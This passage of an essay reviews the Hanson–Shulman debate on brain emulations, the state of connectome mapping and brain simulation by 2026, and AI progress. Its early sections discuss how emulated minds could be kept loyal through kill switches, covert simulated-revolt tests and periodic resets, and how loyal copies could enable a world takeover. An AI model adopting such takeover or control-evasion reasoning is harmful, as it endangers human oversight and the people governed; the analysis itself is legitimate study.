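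Hanson was right that such fears can be self-fulfilling, but a government could take over an em project without expecting a war, either to protect jobs or to stop another country from getting there first. Shulman's scenario is therefore stronger if a state runs the project. A government that wanted control would also care less about the rent its ems could earn, so the argument from opportunity cost has less force against a state than against a company.

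### Whether copies would obey

Shulman's scenario also depends on ems staying loyal to the group that made them. Hanson doubted they would, because a for-profit project would scan people who stayed sane as ems and could earn high wages, and such people are unlikely to be pathologically loyal. He added that twins fight and ideologues split into factions.

In a second post, Shulman used this doubt to argue against Hanson. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer named Alice living on a Google server farm. A new programming language makes their skills obsolete, and copies of another em, Bob, can do the work more cheaply. The Alices can no longer pay for their hardware, so Google is about to evict them, which would end their existence. Most other ems expect the same to happen to them soon, so the Alices would have many potential allies.

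Shulman argued that if the Alices resist eviction, the owners of computers and other capital will probably lose them, and Hanson's prediction that human investors would grow rich will fail. If owners can instead make whole lineages of ems submit to eviction, he argued, a government or company could use the same methods to build an obedient population of ems and take over the world.

Hanson, in *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*, rejected the choice. Ordinary people in many poor societies have accepted starvation, slavery and vast inequality, he wrote, and most of those societies were not totalitarian. He also listed ways to prevent revolts without slavery:

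- Owners could fit hardware that lets them track an em's body and switch it off.
- They could introduce better ems gradually, and avoid keeping copies that will become obsolete together on neighbouring machines.
- They could train a clan for several kinds of work, so that one obsolete skill would not end it.
- They could test ems in simulated revolts and train only those with no history of joining in.
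- Other copies of the same em could own the hardware and carry out the eviction.

If none of these were enough, lenders could guarantee each em a cheap retirement at slow speed. Hanson saw no reason such measures would lead to a world government. Landlords can already repossess property and employers can already check job histories, and this has not produced a totalitarian state.

Simulated revolts are a much stronger test than a check on someone's job history, since an owner could run them thousands of times on exact copies without the copies knowing. But Hanson's reply shows that control over evictions can be spread among many owners. For one ruler to emerge from that situation, somebody would have to use such methods on a large scale before others did. Shulman asked how likely Hanson thought it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead would succeed in doing so. Hanson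 answered that Shulman would first have to convince him of the detailed model behind the fear. Shulman said he had such a model but would need several posts to explain it.

### Superorganisms

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) set out part of that case. He defined a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Bees and the cells of a body behave somewhat like this, and he gave several reasons why copies of a human might do the same.

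Some people believe that what matters in survival is that one's memories and character continue, whichever body or computer carries them. They might consider deletion no worse than forgetting an evening, as long as a copy from the night before takes over. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built a functionally identical copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person would die. Shulman noted that the survey question was about a person's successor and did not cover two copies running side by side.

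An em who regarded deletion as death might still accept it, as a soldier accepts the risk of dying for her country, especially if other copies would carry on her projects. An em's concern for her own future can also lead her to create copies that would accept deletion. If she is about to divide into two copies and cares equally about both, she has a reason to make each care about the other as much as about itself.

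Shulman expected competition to favour any ems that were willing to be deleted. They could work as the spurs in Hanson's book do, and also improve their training by experiment. A group might teach thousands of copies of one em in different ways, keep the copy that learned best as the model for the next generation, and delete the others. With wages near subsistence, even a modest gain in productivity would let such a group outbid self-concerned ems for hardware.

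A superorganism would also have less trouble trusting its members. Armies and police forces have to worry about members who disobey, sell secrets or change their minds. A superorganism could test one saved em exhaustively, place it in staged situations and examine its software directly. It could then run billions of copies from that saved state and replace each one after a short period of work, before its values drifted. Shulman thought this could give a government one loyal observer for every resident.

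The same method could help rivals keep a treaty even if they did not trust each other. Two countries could send joint inspection teams of copies from each side into every laboratory and barracks. The inspectors could send only short, public messages and would regularly return to an earlier saved state, so that neither country could use the inspections to prepare an attack. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes sealed computers for checking secrets, which apply the same idea on a smaller scale.

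Force could have the same result as agreement. Shulman imagined two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could wipe out the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary individuals would consider that a disaster, but a superorganism could regard it as a normal round of deletions and replace those lost using hardware built with the spoils. Its population would have to grow tenfold to recover, which would take a little over three months if its hardware doubled every month.

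Superorganisms might therefore use treaties or conquest to produce a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single authority able to control competition worldwide. Shulman thought the same loyal copies could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship, depending on the values of the people who made them. He advised choosing and testing the first ems carefully for benevolence, because they might become the founders of whatever came later.

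Under this plan, an inspector whose mind returns to the same state every evening can't gradually become disloyal, but it also can't learn from experience. Generals and ministers need to remember what happened last year, so some members would have to keep their memories and might change their minds. Identical copies would also share weaknesses, so an argument or bribe that won over one would probably win over the rest. These problems make a stable superorganism harder to build, but one might still last the few months that a takeover would require.

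### Many clans or one authority

Two years earlier, Hanson's main objection to such groups had been that early copies would not cooperate enough to support strong cartels. The clans in *The Age of Em*, with their close trust and short-lived spurs, are much more like Shulman's superorganisms. But Hanson expected many clans to compete, and loyalty within a clan doesn't show that it will defeat or absorb the others. Shulman's conclusion requires either a large lead or a treaty that nearly every clan will accept.

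According to Shulman, Bostrom feared that an emulation with objectionable values might improve its own intelligence and take over the world. He also feared that if nobody took over, unrestrained competition might gradually remove happiness, humour and even conscious experience from the surviving emulations. Superorganisms would increase the first danger by making a takeover easier, but they would reduce the second by making it easier to create an authority that could restrain competition.

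Competition could do this damage through many small changes that each looked worthwhile. If an alteration makes ems more productive but risks madness or a change in values, a clan that refuses it may no longer be able to pay for its hardware. Shulman also cited Hanson's own paper on space settlement. In a race between colonists, those who spend nearly everything on travelling faster reach new places first, but they have little left to make anyone's life good. Shulman concluded that ems who foresaw this would try to form a singleton before they spread to other stars.

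In 2008, Hanson had denied that people would want such a deal. He argued that as long as trades harm nobody outside them, a free market in em labour already leaves no deal that would make everyone better off. In his view, possible people would rather have a chance at a short life than no life, and anyone alive today who could save some capital would benefit enormously from unrestrained growth in the number of ems. Shulman replied that possible people can't take part in a deal made now.

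Hanson's condition is the weak point, because the dangers that worried Bostrom and Shulman are harms to outsiders. A clan that adopts a risky alteration pressures every other clan to do the same, and a colonist who uses up a star's resources leaves less for everyone who comes later. If such harms are large, a world of many competing ems needs a common authority to limit them. That authority would need enough power to enforce its rules on every clan, and the first group able to build it might not share everyone else's values.

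## How far brain emulation has got

By late 2026 nobody had emulated a whole animal, not even a worm with 302 neurons. Researchers had complete wiring maps of worms and fruit flies, and models based on those maps reproduced a few of the animals' behaviours. Of the three technologies in the 2008 Roadmap, scanning had improved the most. Some computers could hold a rough model of a human brain, but renting one would have cost far more than hiring a person. Functional models were furthest behind, because neuroscientists still knew little about how synapses in a living brain change over hours and days.

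### Mapping the wiring

A connectome starts as a stack of images. Software traces each neuron from one image to the next, and people then correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. For the first worm connectome, published in 1986, people did all the tracing themselves. In International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, the biologist Gerry Rubin recalls that the team had planned to use a computer but found it far too weak, so they used photographic prints and coloured markers instead.

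The table shows how far the maps have got. Most of the figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Best wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete maps of a female's brain and of a male's brain and nerve cord |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain |
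| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain |

The FlyWire Consortium finished the female fly's map in October 2024. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, mapping a fly's brain took hundreds of scientists six years, even with AI doing much of the tracing. Much work remains after the imaging. In the human sample, experts had fully proofread only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

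Mapping has become much cheaper. Mapping the first worm cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, while recent work on young zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At that rate, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, close to the low end of a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a foundation that funds medical research. The Trust expected imaging to cost $200–300 million and proofreading $7–21 billion. The whole job would take up to 17 years.

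Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay from Asimov Press, argues that a team could now map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. He led the work on the 2025 report, and he gives three reasons for the lower figure:

- Expansion microscopy swells tissue to about twenty times its normal size, so that light microscopes can show connections that used to need an electron microscope.
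- Protein "barcodes" make each neuron light up in its own colour, which makes it easier to trace.
- PATHFINDER, a program from Google, can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour.

A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. If the PATHFINDER figure is the speed of one copy of the program, one copy would take about 850 years to proofread a mouse brain, and 170 copies could do it in five. Proofreading at this speed is therefore practical if the program stays accurate across a whole brain. The total of $100 million is more ambitious, because the cost per neuron would have to fall another seventyfold, from $100 to $1.43. The earlier fall, from $16,500 to $100, was larger but took about forty years. Researchers cited by the McGovern Institute expect a map of the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years.

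A human brain is about 2,400 times as large as a mouse's. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo by the LessWrong user djbinder, estimates that scanning a human brain would cost about $100 billion with today's electron microscopes and might cost $4 billion with expansion microscopy. The lower figure assumes that somebody can combine an existing way of preparing tissue that shows individual synapses with much faster microscopes that so far work only at a lower resolution. Scanning one brain in a year would take about 16,000 of these microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers.

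### What the models reproduce

The worm's wiring has been known for forty years, yet no model reproduces the worm's full range of behavior. djbinder considers BAAIWorm the most advanced model. It reproduces basic movements in a simulated body, but it can't learn because its connections never change. It also doesn't represent any particular worm.

Fly models are more impressive given the size of the brain. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the FlyWire map to build a model of the whole adult fly brain. Every simulated neuron followed the same simple rule. It added up its incoming signals, let the total slowly leak away, and fired if the total passed a threshold. When the team activated the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to neurons involved in feeding, in reasonable agreement with recordings from real flies. The team did not have to work out how a fly decides to eat before building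 the model, which is modest evidence for Hanson's view that engineers can copy a brain without understanding its design. However, the behaviours tested, feeding and grooming, are fairly direct responses to a stimulus.

A wiring map doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how each cell responds to its inputs. Researchers need recordings from living animals to learn that, and these lag well behind the maps. Zanichelli and colleagues found no recording of more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see each one fire. The closest attempts covered about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's nervous system, usually with 1 to 30 readings a second, which is too slow to catch every signal. The most neurons recorded at once in a mouse is about a million, or 1% of the brain.

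Physical limits make it unlikely that anyone will record a whole mammal's brain in this way in the foreseeable future. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend collecting wiring, molecular and activity data from the same small animals to learn how a cell's structure predicts its behaviour. Modellers could then apply what they learn to a scan of a larger brain. Expansion microscopy should help, because it can show which receptor proteins a synapse contains, whereas electron microscopes show mostly its shape. Nobody has yet shown that these predictions are accurate enough for an emulation.

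### Learning over hours and days

Brains change while they run, and the slower changes are harder to model. The table follows djbinder's account.

| Change | Typical time | State of the models |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron responds to a signal | Milliseconds | Well-tested equations |
| A synapse briefly strengthens or weakens | Under a second to several seconds | Simplified rules in common use |
| A synapse strengthens or weakens lastingly | Minutes to hours | Rules that fit laboratory experiments but may fail in natural conditions |
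| Synapses form and disappear | Days to weeks | Least understood |

The main difficulty is measurement. To learn how a synapse changes over a day, researchers would like to look at it closely in the morning and again in the evening. But the imaging methods with fine enough resolution require dead tissue, so researchers get only one look. They can watch neurons in a dish repeatedly, but those neurons may not behave as they would in a brain.

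One way around this problem is to grow many neurons, stimulate them in different ways and destroy each at a chosen moment to see what has changed. djbinder roughly estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and that 100 million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements an emulation needs, and nobody has even tried to work out the complete rules for one type of neuron.

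Errors in these rules could matter a lot. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and small genetic differences all affect how people learn or feel, while leaving the brain's wiring mostly unchanged. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might therefore resemble the original person after years on an unfamiliar drug.

Some em jobs might not require long-term learning. One of Hanson's short-lived spurs might complete an hour's task without forming lasting memories if it otherwise behaved normally. But djbinder expects an emulation with fixed connections to behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. Even if it did so for an hour, the person scanned would have to learn the job beforehand, and no copy could be trained for a new one.

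Hanson claims that the parts of a brain are easier to understand than its organisation. The work done in the forty years since the first worm map suggests that the parts are hard to understand too, but it doesn't show that the organisation is any easier, since nobody can explain in detail how a mouse thinks.

### Eon Systems' virtual fly

On 8 March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, claimed to have gone much further. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced that his company had connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body. He called the result "a real uploaded animal" and said it had "91% behavior accuracy". A video showed the simulated fly walking, grooming itself and eating. Andregg thanked Hanson and Sandberg among the company's advisers.

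Eon had joined Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation of a fly's body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay on LessWrong, explains the demonstration as a loop of four steps:

1. The virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, which activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and activity spreads through its roughly 140,000 neurons.
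3. Eon's software reads a few hand-picked neurons that carry signals from brain to body, and translates their activity into commands such as "turn left" or "groom".
4. Controllers in the body model carry out the command, which changes what the fly senses next.

The controllers could already produce walking and grooming before Eon attached a brain model. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn a command to walk into movements of six legs, and Eon modelled none of them. The essay points out that a short script could have produced much the same video by making the fly groom if there was dust, eat if there was sugar, and otherwise walk. The brain model may have been doing something more interesting, but viewers couldn't tell from the video.

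Neuroscientists outside the project were unconvinced. In *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), an article in The Verge, Alexander Bates of Harvard Medical School said Eon had not explained its 91% figure and that the fly's behaviour needed testing against real data. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal wanted a technical report detailed enough for others to reproduce the work. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said the group was "not even close" to capturing the whole brain, because the model lacked details such as the strength of connections. Eon had used the number of synapses between two neurons as a stand-in for the strength of their connection.

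Even the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, objected. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* notes that the flickering neurons in the video came from a second model, of the fly's visual system, and not from the one directing the body. The foundation wants developers to check whether a model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's. A model that reaches the food through different neural activity would fail this test.

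Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), appeared two days after the announcement and was more cautious, describing the fly as "very much a work-in-progress". Andregg had also said at the start that the fly couldn't form long-term memories. He stood by the word "uploaded", telling The Verge that there are different levels of upload.

A team at the University of Washington answered with a deliberately absurd experiment. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected the wiring of a worm, which has no legs, to the body of a fly and trained artificial networks to translate between the two until the fly walked. Reviewers for the journal eLife welcomed the warning but found the experiment incomplete. Worms make rhythmic movements too, so their wiring might have helped, and the team hadn't tried a scrambled or random network in its place. The experiment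 also differs from Eon's, which relied on hand-picked links, but it does show that lifelike walking is poor evidence of a faithful brain model.

The dispute leaves open how accurate a model has to be. One reader of the LessWrong essay thought crude models of neurons might be good enough in a large brain, where each neuron matters less, and noted that artificial networks keep working after engineers remove or simplify many of their parts. Another replied that this holds only if the errors are independent and so tend to cancel out. A tiny dose of LSD has a large effect because it pushes many synapses in the same direction, and a mistake in a cell model copied across the whole brain could do the same. The second reader's point seems more important for emulation, because modellers will use the same few rules for billions of cells.

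The missing nerve cord should be the easiest gap in Eon's work to fill, since the map of the male fly includes one. Eon also says it wants to emulate a mouse brain within two years. That would be remarkable, since even Schons's optimistic plan allows five years for the map alone.

### What a human emulation would cost to run

The largest brain simulation so far had 86 billion simple neurons, as many as a human brain. Researchers at Fudan University in China ran it on 14,000 graphics chips in 2024, to test the computers rather than to copy anyone's brain. Schons reports that it ran at 1/120 of real speed, so the roughly five minutes of brain activity it covered would have taken about ten hours. The team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the number in a real brain.

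Zanichelli and colleagues also estimated the computation needed for a more realistic model, which divides each neuron into five compartments and includes ion channels. Using their figures, djbinder calculated that 170 trillion synapses, at about 80,000 operations a second each, would need 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in total. The neurons add only 2%. The 2008 Roadmap had estimated 10²² for a model with ion channels, about 700 times as much. The new figure is lower partly because five compartments is a coarse division of a cell, and it leaves out long-term learning.

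That much arithmetic would occupy about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which companies mostly use for AI. Moving data in and out of memory would raise that to at least 400,000. But most neurons in the cortex fire only 1 to 5 times a second, so a program that updates a synapse only when a signal arrives can skip nearly all the work. The main constraint is then the memory needed to store the state of every synapse. djbinder concluded that one emulation running at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, it would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

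The lower end of this range, 10,000 chips, may be too low. djbinder puts the stored data at 3 to 5 petabytes, which would fill about 37,500 to 62,500 chips at 80 gigabytes each. Fitting it on 10,000 would require a more compact way to store the same information.

Hanson argues that ems would matter once they cost less to run than the workers they would replace. At the central estimate of 20,000 chips, an em would cost $40,000 an hour. To compete with a worker who earns $50 an hour, the price must fall by a factor of 800, or nearly ten halvings. Hanson's 2001 growth model assumed that computer prices halve every two years, so the wait would be about 19 years. The table applies the same rate to other cases. The first row assumes that the same hardware runs the em at five times human speed, so each hour of rent buys five hours of work.

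| Present cost of an hour of em work | Years until it costs $200 | Years until it costs $50 |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 11 | 15 |
| $40,000 | 15 | 19 |
| $80,000 | 17 | 21 |

If prices halved only every three years, the waits would range from 16 to 32 years. The price of memory matters most here, and it may not fall as fast as the price of arithmetic. Even so, ems could compete with human workers around the 2040s if the other two technologies were ready. If cell models arrived twenty years later than that, an hour of em work would cost about five cents by the time the first em ran, creating the hardware overhang that worried Sandberg and Shulman.

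Speed is a bigger problem for *The Age of Em* than price. Hanson's typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, but djbinder calculates that present hardware could reach only about five times. The model must update every neuron every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the chips must finish before the next update starts. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds for each update, and the calculation alone takes about 11. At 1,000 times, they would have a tenth of a microsecond, less than a signal takes to cross the network and return. Adding more chips wouldn't solve this, so ems as fast as Hanson's would need a very different machine design, perhaps one that puts memory and processing in the same place, as brains do.

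### When a human emulation might arrive

The question-and-answer page *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives 2064 as the median arrival date for brain emulation in Sandberg's statistical forecast.

Schons suggests the 2030s for a convincing mouse emulation and the late 2040s for the first human one. He expects the mouse to cost about $1 billion and the human tens of billions. These dates depend on somebody first emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly. He says the costs could easily be ten times higher and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, so it could arrive anywhere from the late 2040s to the late 2090s. That range includes Sandberg's median and falls within the century that Hanson allowed in 2016.

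The emulations forecast for these dates may not be ems. In djbinder's reading, Schons is forecasting a generic human brain with fixed connections, whereas an em would copy a particular person's brain and its connections could change. Hanson's "century or so" for a working em therefore still looks reasonable, and progress since 2016 gives little reason to expect one much sooner.

Very capable AI could shorten the wait, but djbinder thinks some steps would still take months. Growing neurons and measuring how they change would take 3 to 12 months, testing the method on mice 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human brain another 2 to 4. These steps mostly have to happen in order, so together they would take 7 to 20 months if nothing goes badly wrong. The estimate assumes that AI has already removed every delay that isn't physical, and that somebody is willing to spend about $10 billion on equipment.

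### Whether money is the main obstacle

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, or at most 5,000 counting those in neighbouring areas. According to djbinder, the field probably receives no more than a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Anyone who thinks Hanson was right about the technology could argue that it is late because it has had so little funding.

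A lack of money explains the slow progress in scanning fairly well. FlyWire showed that a large, organised team can finish a map, and mapping a mouse brain would mostly take more microscopes, better software and several years of work. Money is a weaker explanation for the slow progress in modelling. Worms are cheap to keep and their wiring has been available since 1986, so modellers were not waiting for a scan. But they lacked good recordings, which more money might have produced earlier.

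The Blue Brain Project began in 2005, and the European Union later pursued related goals through its Human Brain Project, which had a budget of about €1 billion for the decade from 2013. An essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data but says several of its original goals proved harder than expected. It also argues that the programme started too early, when there wasn't even a computer model of a worm. A billion euros would buy more today, but djbinder doubts that such a small field could absorb a billion dollars quickly, because training people and building laboratories takes years.

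New projects continue to attract support. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data and reports doubts that it is feasible or would be useful.

Hanson expected investors to fund brain emulation in the hope of profit, but only once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars. Schons estimates that an attempt would cost tens of billions and take more than twenty years, so the lack of investors doesn't contradict Hanson. It does show a weakness in relying on profit, because the field first needs decades of research on worms, flies and mice, and emulations of those animals couldn't do paid work.

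## What progress in AI shows about the order

AI has advanced much faster since 2012 than Hanson's projection of two to four centuries allowed, and it now looks more likely than emulation to reach human level first. It still can't do most people's jobs, and its effects on employment and output have been modest. Hanson has softened his forecast but not withdrawn it. In 2026 he saw "a substantial chance" that the first human-level AI would be an emulation.

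### What trained networks do to each side's case

A large language model begins as a network with billions of adjustable connections, set at random. A training program feeds it a passage of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts every connection slightly to make the right answer more likely. After a very large number of these steps, the network can hold a conversation, write software and solve hard mathematical problems, even though nobody programmed in the knowledge these tasks require.

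Hanson described a choice between designing a mind, which requires a theory of how intelligence is organised, and copying one, which requires only good models of the brain's parts. Training an AI system requires neither such a theory nor such models. The people who build language models can't explain in detail how those systems work, just as the makers of an emulation would not know how its thoughts arise. Emulation has therefore lost the main advantage Hanson claimed for it, and this weakens his forecast more than any single test result could.

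His belief that a mind needs an enormous amount of content has held up better, since language models need vast amounts of text. But he wrongly expected people to take centuries to build up that content, one piece of software at a time, whereas a training run takes months. The people who wrote the text had already sorted and explained much of the world, though, so it isn't quite the raw data he had dismissed in 2008. A network trained on it gains some of the knowledge that an em would get from a scan, but not any one person's memories.

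In a 2026 interview, Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, Hanson said that language models trained on writers like him, who argued carefully but lacked prestige, had come to agree with many of them. He thought the models gave less weight to an author's standing than people do. He also said that the models had learned the basics of most academic fields without identifying where the fields contradict one another. He thinks human specialists mostly fail at this too, so the models' failure doesn't clearly support his theory that brains are better integrated than other software.

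Yudkowsky was right that AI would not need to closely resemble a brain, and that it could absorb much human knowledge from the Internet. But he imagined that programmers would first build a mind able to understand text, and that this mind would then start reading. In practice, training on text produced whatever understanding the models have.

He was also wrong about how much theory the builders would need. In 2008, one of the hopes he dismissed was running the best neural networks on as much computing power as a brain has, which is fairly close to what AI companies did. The transformer, the network layout behind most language models, is an insight into how to train large networks efficiently. It could count as one of the ten or so insights he thought were missing, but it explains much less about thinking than the work on probability and causation that he gave as his example.

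Yudkowsky's mistakes weaken his forecast less than Hanson's weaken his. If AI needs fewer deep insights than Yudkowsky thought, it should arrive sooner, and he had also warned that people with shallow insights would by default build the first powerful AI. Hanson expected a long delay that would let emulation overtake AI, but that delay disappears if content is easier to gather than he thought.

The evidence on lumpiness is mixed. One general method now works for language, images and computer code, which is a larger lump than Hanson expected. But as he expected, several companies have developed it in parallel through a long series of improvements, and none has left the others far behind.

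### Recent measures against a wait of centuries

At the rates typical of Hanson's survey, a subfield of AI covers 0.25% to 0.5% of the distance to human level each year. At that pace, the 14 years from 2012 to 2026 would have added 3.5 to 7 percentage points. The rate Henry Kautz gave for language in 2016 would have added five points over the following decade.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks a model can complete. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, succeeded half the time at tasks of 3.5 minutes, and that GPT-5, released in August 2025, did so at tasks of 214 minutes. This 61-fold increase in 29 months amounts to a doubling about every five months. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%, which barely changes the trend. METR has since estimated at least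 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned in May 2026 that measurements beyond 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks.

Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems from Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems and dropped some in between.

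AI systems have also begun to do AI research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the figure needs independent confirmation. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering in two case studies, but the original researchers rejected both results.

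None of these measures is a percentage of the distance to human level, so they can't refute the survey directly, and the remaining distance could be much longer than it looks. But it is hard to define human-level language ability in a way that makes the progress since 2016 worth only five points out of a hundred. The most likely error is Hanson's assumption of a constant pace. The few late respondents who told him that progress was speeding up seem to have been right.

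The projection may still hold for some subfields, such as robotic grasping, which had barely advanced in Hanson's survey. Tests like METR's and Epoch's mostly use tasks with clear goals and easily checked answers. Hanson told Info-Tech Research Group that current AI should do well at constructing things that fit well-defined rules, which is why he thought mathematics would follow software. If machines can't replace most workers until they handle objects as well as people do, fast progress in software shortens the wait by less than the test scores suggest.

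### Jobs, output and expert forecasts

Before chatbots became popular, Hanson looked for signs of an automation revolution in the American labour market. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2020) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019. The reports came from O*NET, a US government database that describes what each occupation involves. Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15% of the variation in how automated jobs were. The 25 best predictors among the database's 251 job features explained about 55%.

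If a new kind of automation had been spreading, those features should have changed over the twenty years, because machines would have been taking over different kinds of work. They didn't change, and most of them fit traditional automation. Jobs had become somewhat easier to automate because the jobs themselves had changed. Increases in automation also didn't predict changes in pay or employment. Scholl and Hanson concluded that no revolution had begun. That was a reasonable conclusion, but the data stop three years before ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about language models. Repeating the test on reports from the 2020s would show whether the pattern has changed.

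More recent evidence still shows only modest effects. An August 2026 paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, did find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes a study of programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

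These findings support Hanson's doubts about how soon AI will replace workers, but they give little support to his forecast that emulations would come first. Slow adoption would delay AI's effects without bringing emulations any closer. Employers would also have to reorganise their work to use early ems.

Many experts also expect full human-level AI to take decades. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute counted AI as reaching this level only if it outperformed nearly all professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it around 2050. Together these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The institute has said that, judging by recent test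 results, the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

A date of 2050 is still about 140 years earlier than the earliest date that Hanson's typical rates implied. It is also 14 years before Sandberg's median of 2064 for emulation, although that gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either date. Someone who accepts both forecasts should expect AI first, but shouldn't be surprised if emulation comes first. The case against emulation-first is much stronger if recent trends in AI continue, because the progress in brain emulation described earlier shows no sign of a similar trend.

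### How Hanson's forecast has changed

Before *The Age of Em* came out, Hanson was already planning to study a rival to brain emulation. His May 2015 George Mason University proposal, *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, lists three kinds of AI that might reach human level first: brain emulations, a steady accumulation of software tools, and a dramatic breakthrough in the design of minds. Hanson proposed to spend three years studying the second. Open Philanthropy supported the project with about $264,500 from 2016 to 2019.

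Hanson planned to collect models of what software costs to write, test and adapt, and apply them to systems close to human level, assuming that these would have much the same costs and benefits as existing software. He also thought the transition to AI would be easier to forecast than one to emulations, because unfinished software is worth much more than an unfinished emulation. AI companies have since been able to sell each improvement, which supports this point. His assumption about costs has proved less accurate, because engineers improve a trained network mostly by training it again with more data and computing power, not by writing and maintaining more code.

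A few months into the project, Hanson, in *This AI boom will also bust*, compared progress in AI to innovation in pipes. An innovation that makes all pipes cheaper could be worth as much as everyone now spends on pipes, but one that improves only the largest pipes is worth much less, because most of the value may lie in many small uses. He thought the machine learning of the time resembled the second kind. Language models look more like the first, since people use a single model for thousands of small tasks. The boom was still growing ten years later, although a useful technology can still attract too much investment.

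Hanson later became more confident in his book, for a reason that no longer required emulations to come first. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he raised his estimate of the chance that the book would be a useful guide from at least 5% to 80%. Scott Alexander had quoted the earlier figure as 10%. Hanson argued that an old technology survives alongside a new one if both must work in many different conditions. Steel has not eliminated wood, and people still walk despite cars and trains. Mental work is at least as varied, so he expected brains to remain better than other software at some of it.

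Human brains have a general handicap because their hardware doesn't improve. Hanson pointed out that ems wouldn't have this handicap, because they could run on the same computers as any other software. He therefore expected ems, whenever they arrived, to win back many of the jobs that people had lost to machines. He wrote that the book would still be relevant even if ems earned only 10% of the world's income.

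Two programs can run on the same computers at different costs. By the estimates given earlier, one em would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 of today's chips, while a language model can serve many users at once on a tiny fraction of that number. To win a task back from AI, an em would have to be far better at it, or far more efficient than current estimates suggest. The 80% is also less bold than it looks, because Hanson worded his claim to cover a period after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, so it can't turn out false if they never do.

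He also set aside the possibility that one research team would "invent" general AI, calling that scenario "pretty crazy". Nothing so sudden has happened. In the post, he treats gradual progress by many teams as a reason to expect ems to find plenty of work, but such progress can still produce software that does nearly everything before an em exists.

By 2023 Hanson no longer singled out emulation as the likely cause of the next growth mode. In a restatement of his views that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he expected the world economy to start doubling every few months sometime in the next few centuries, with the transition taking about a decade. He thought the most likely cause was AI, perhaps as brain emulations, "but perhaps also in more alien forms".

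The critic who quoted him asked what justifies extending such a trend. Nobody would use the pace of past economic change to predict the effects of a huge nuclear bomb, because we know how bombs work and can reason from that. Hanson replied in the comments that the critic had offered no other basis for estimating rates. That is a fair complaint about estimates of speed, but we now have direct evidence from both technologies about which would come first, and it deserves more weight than a pattern drawn from two or three transitions.

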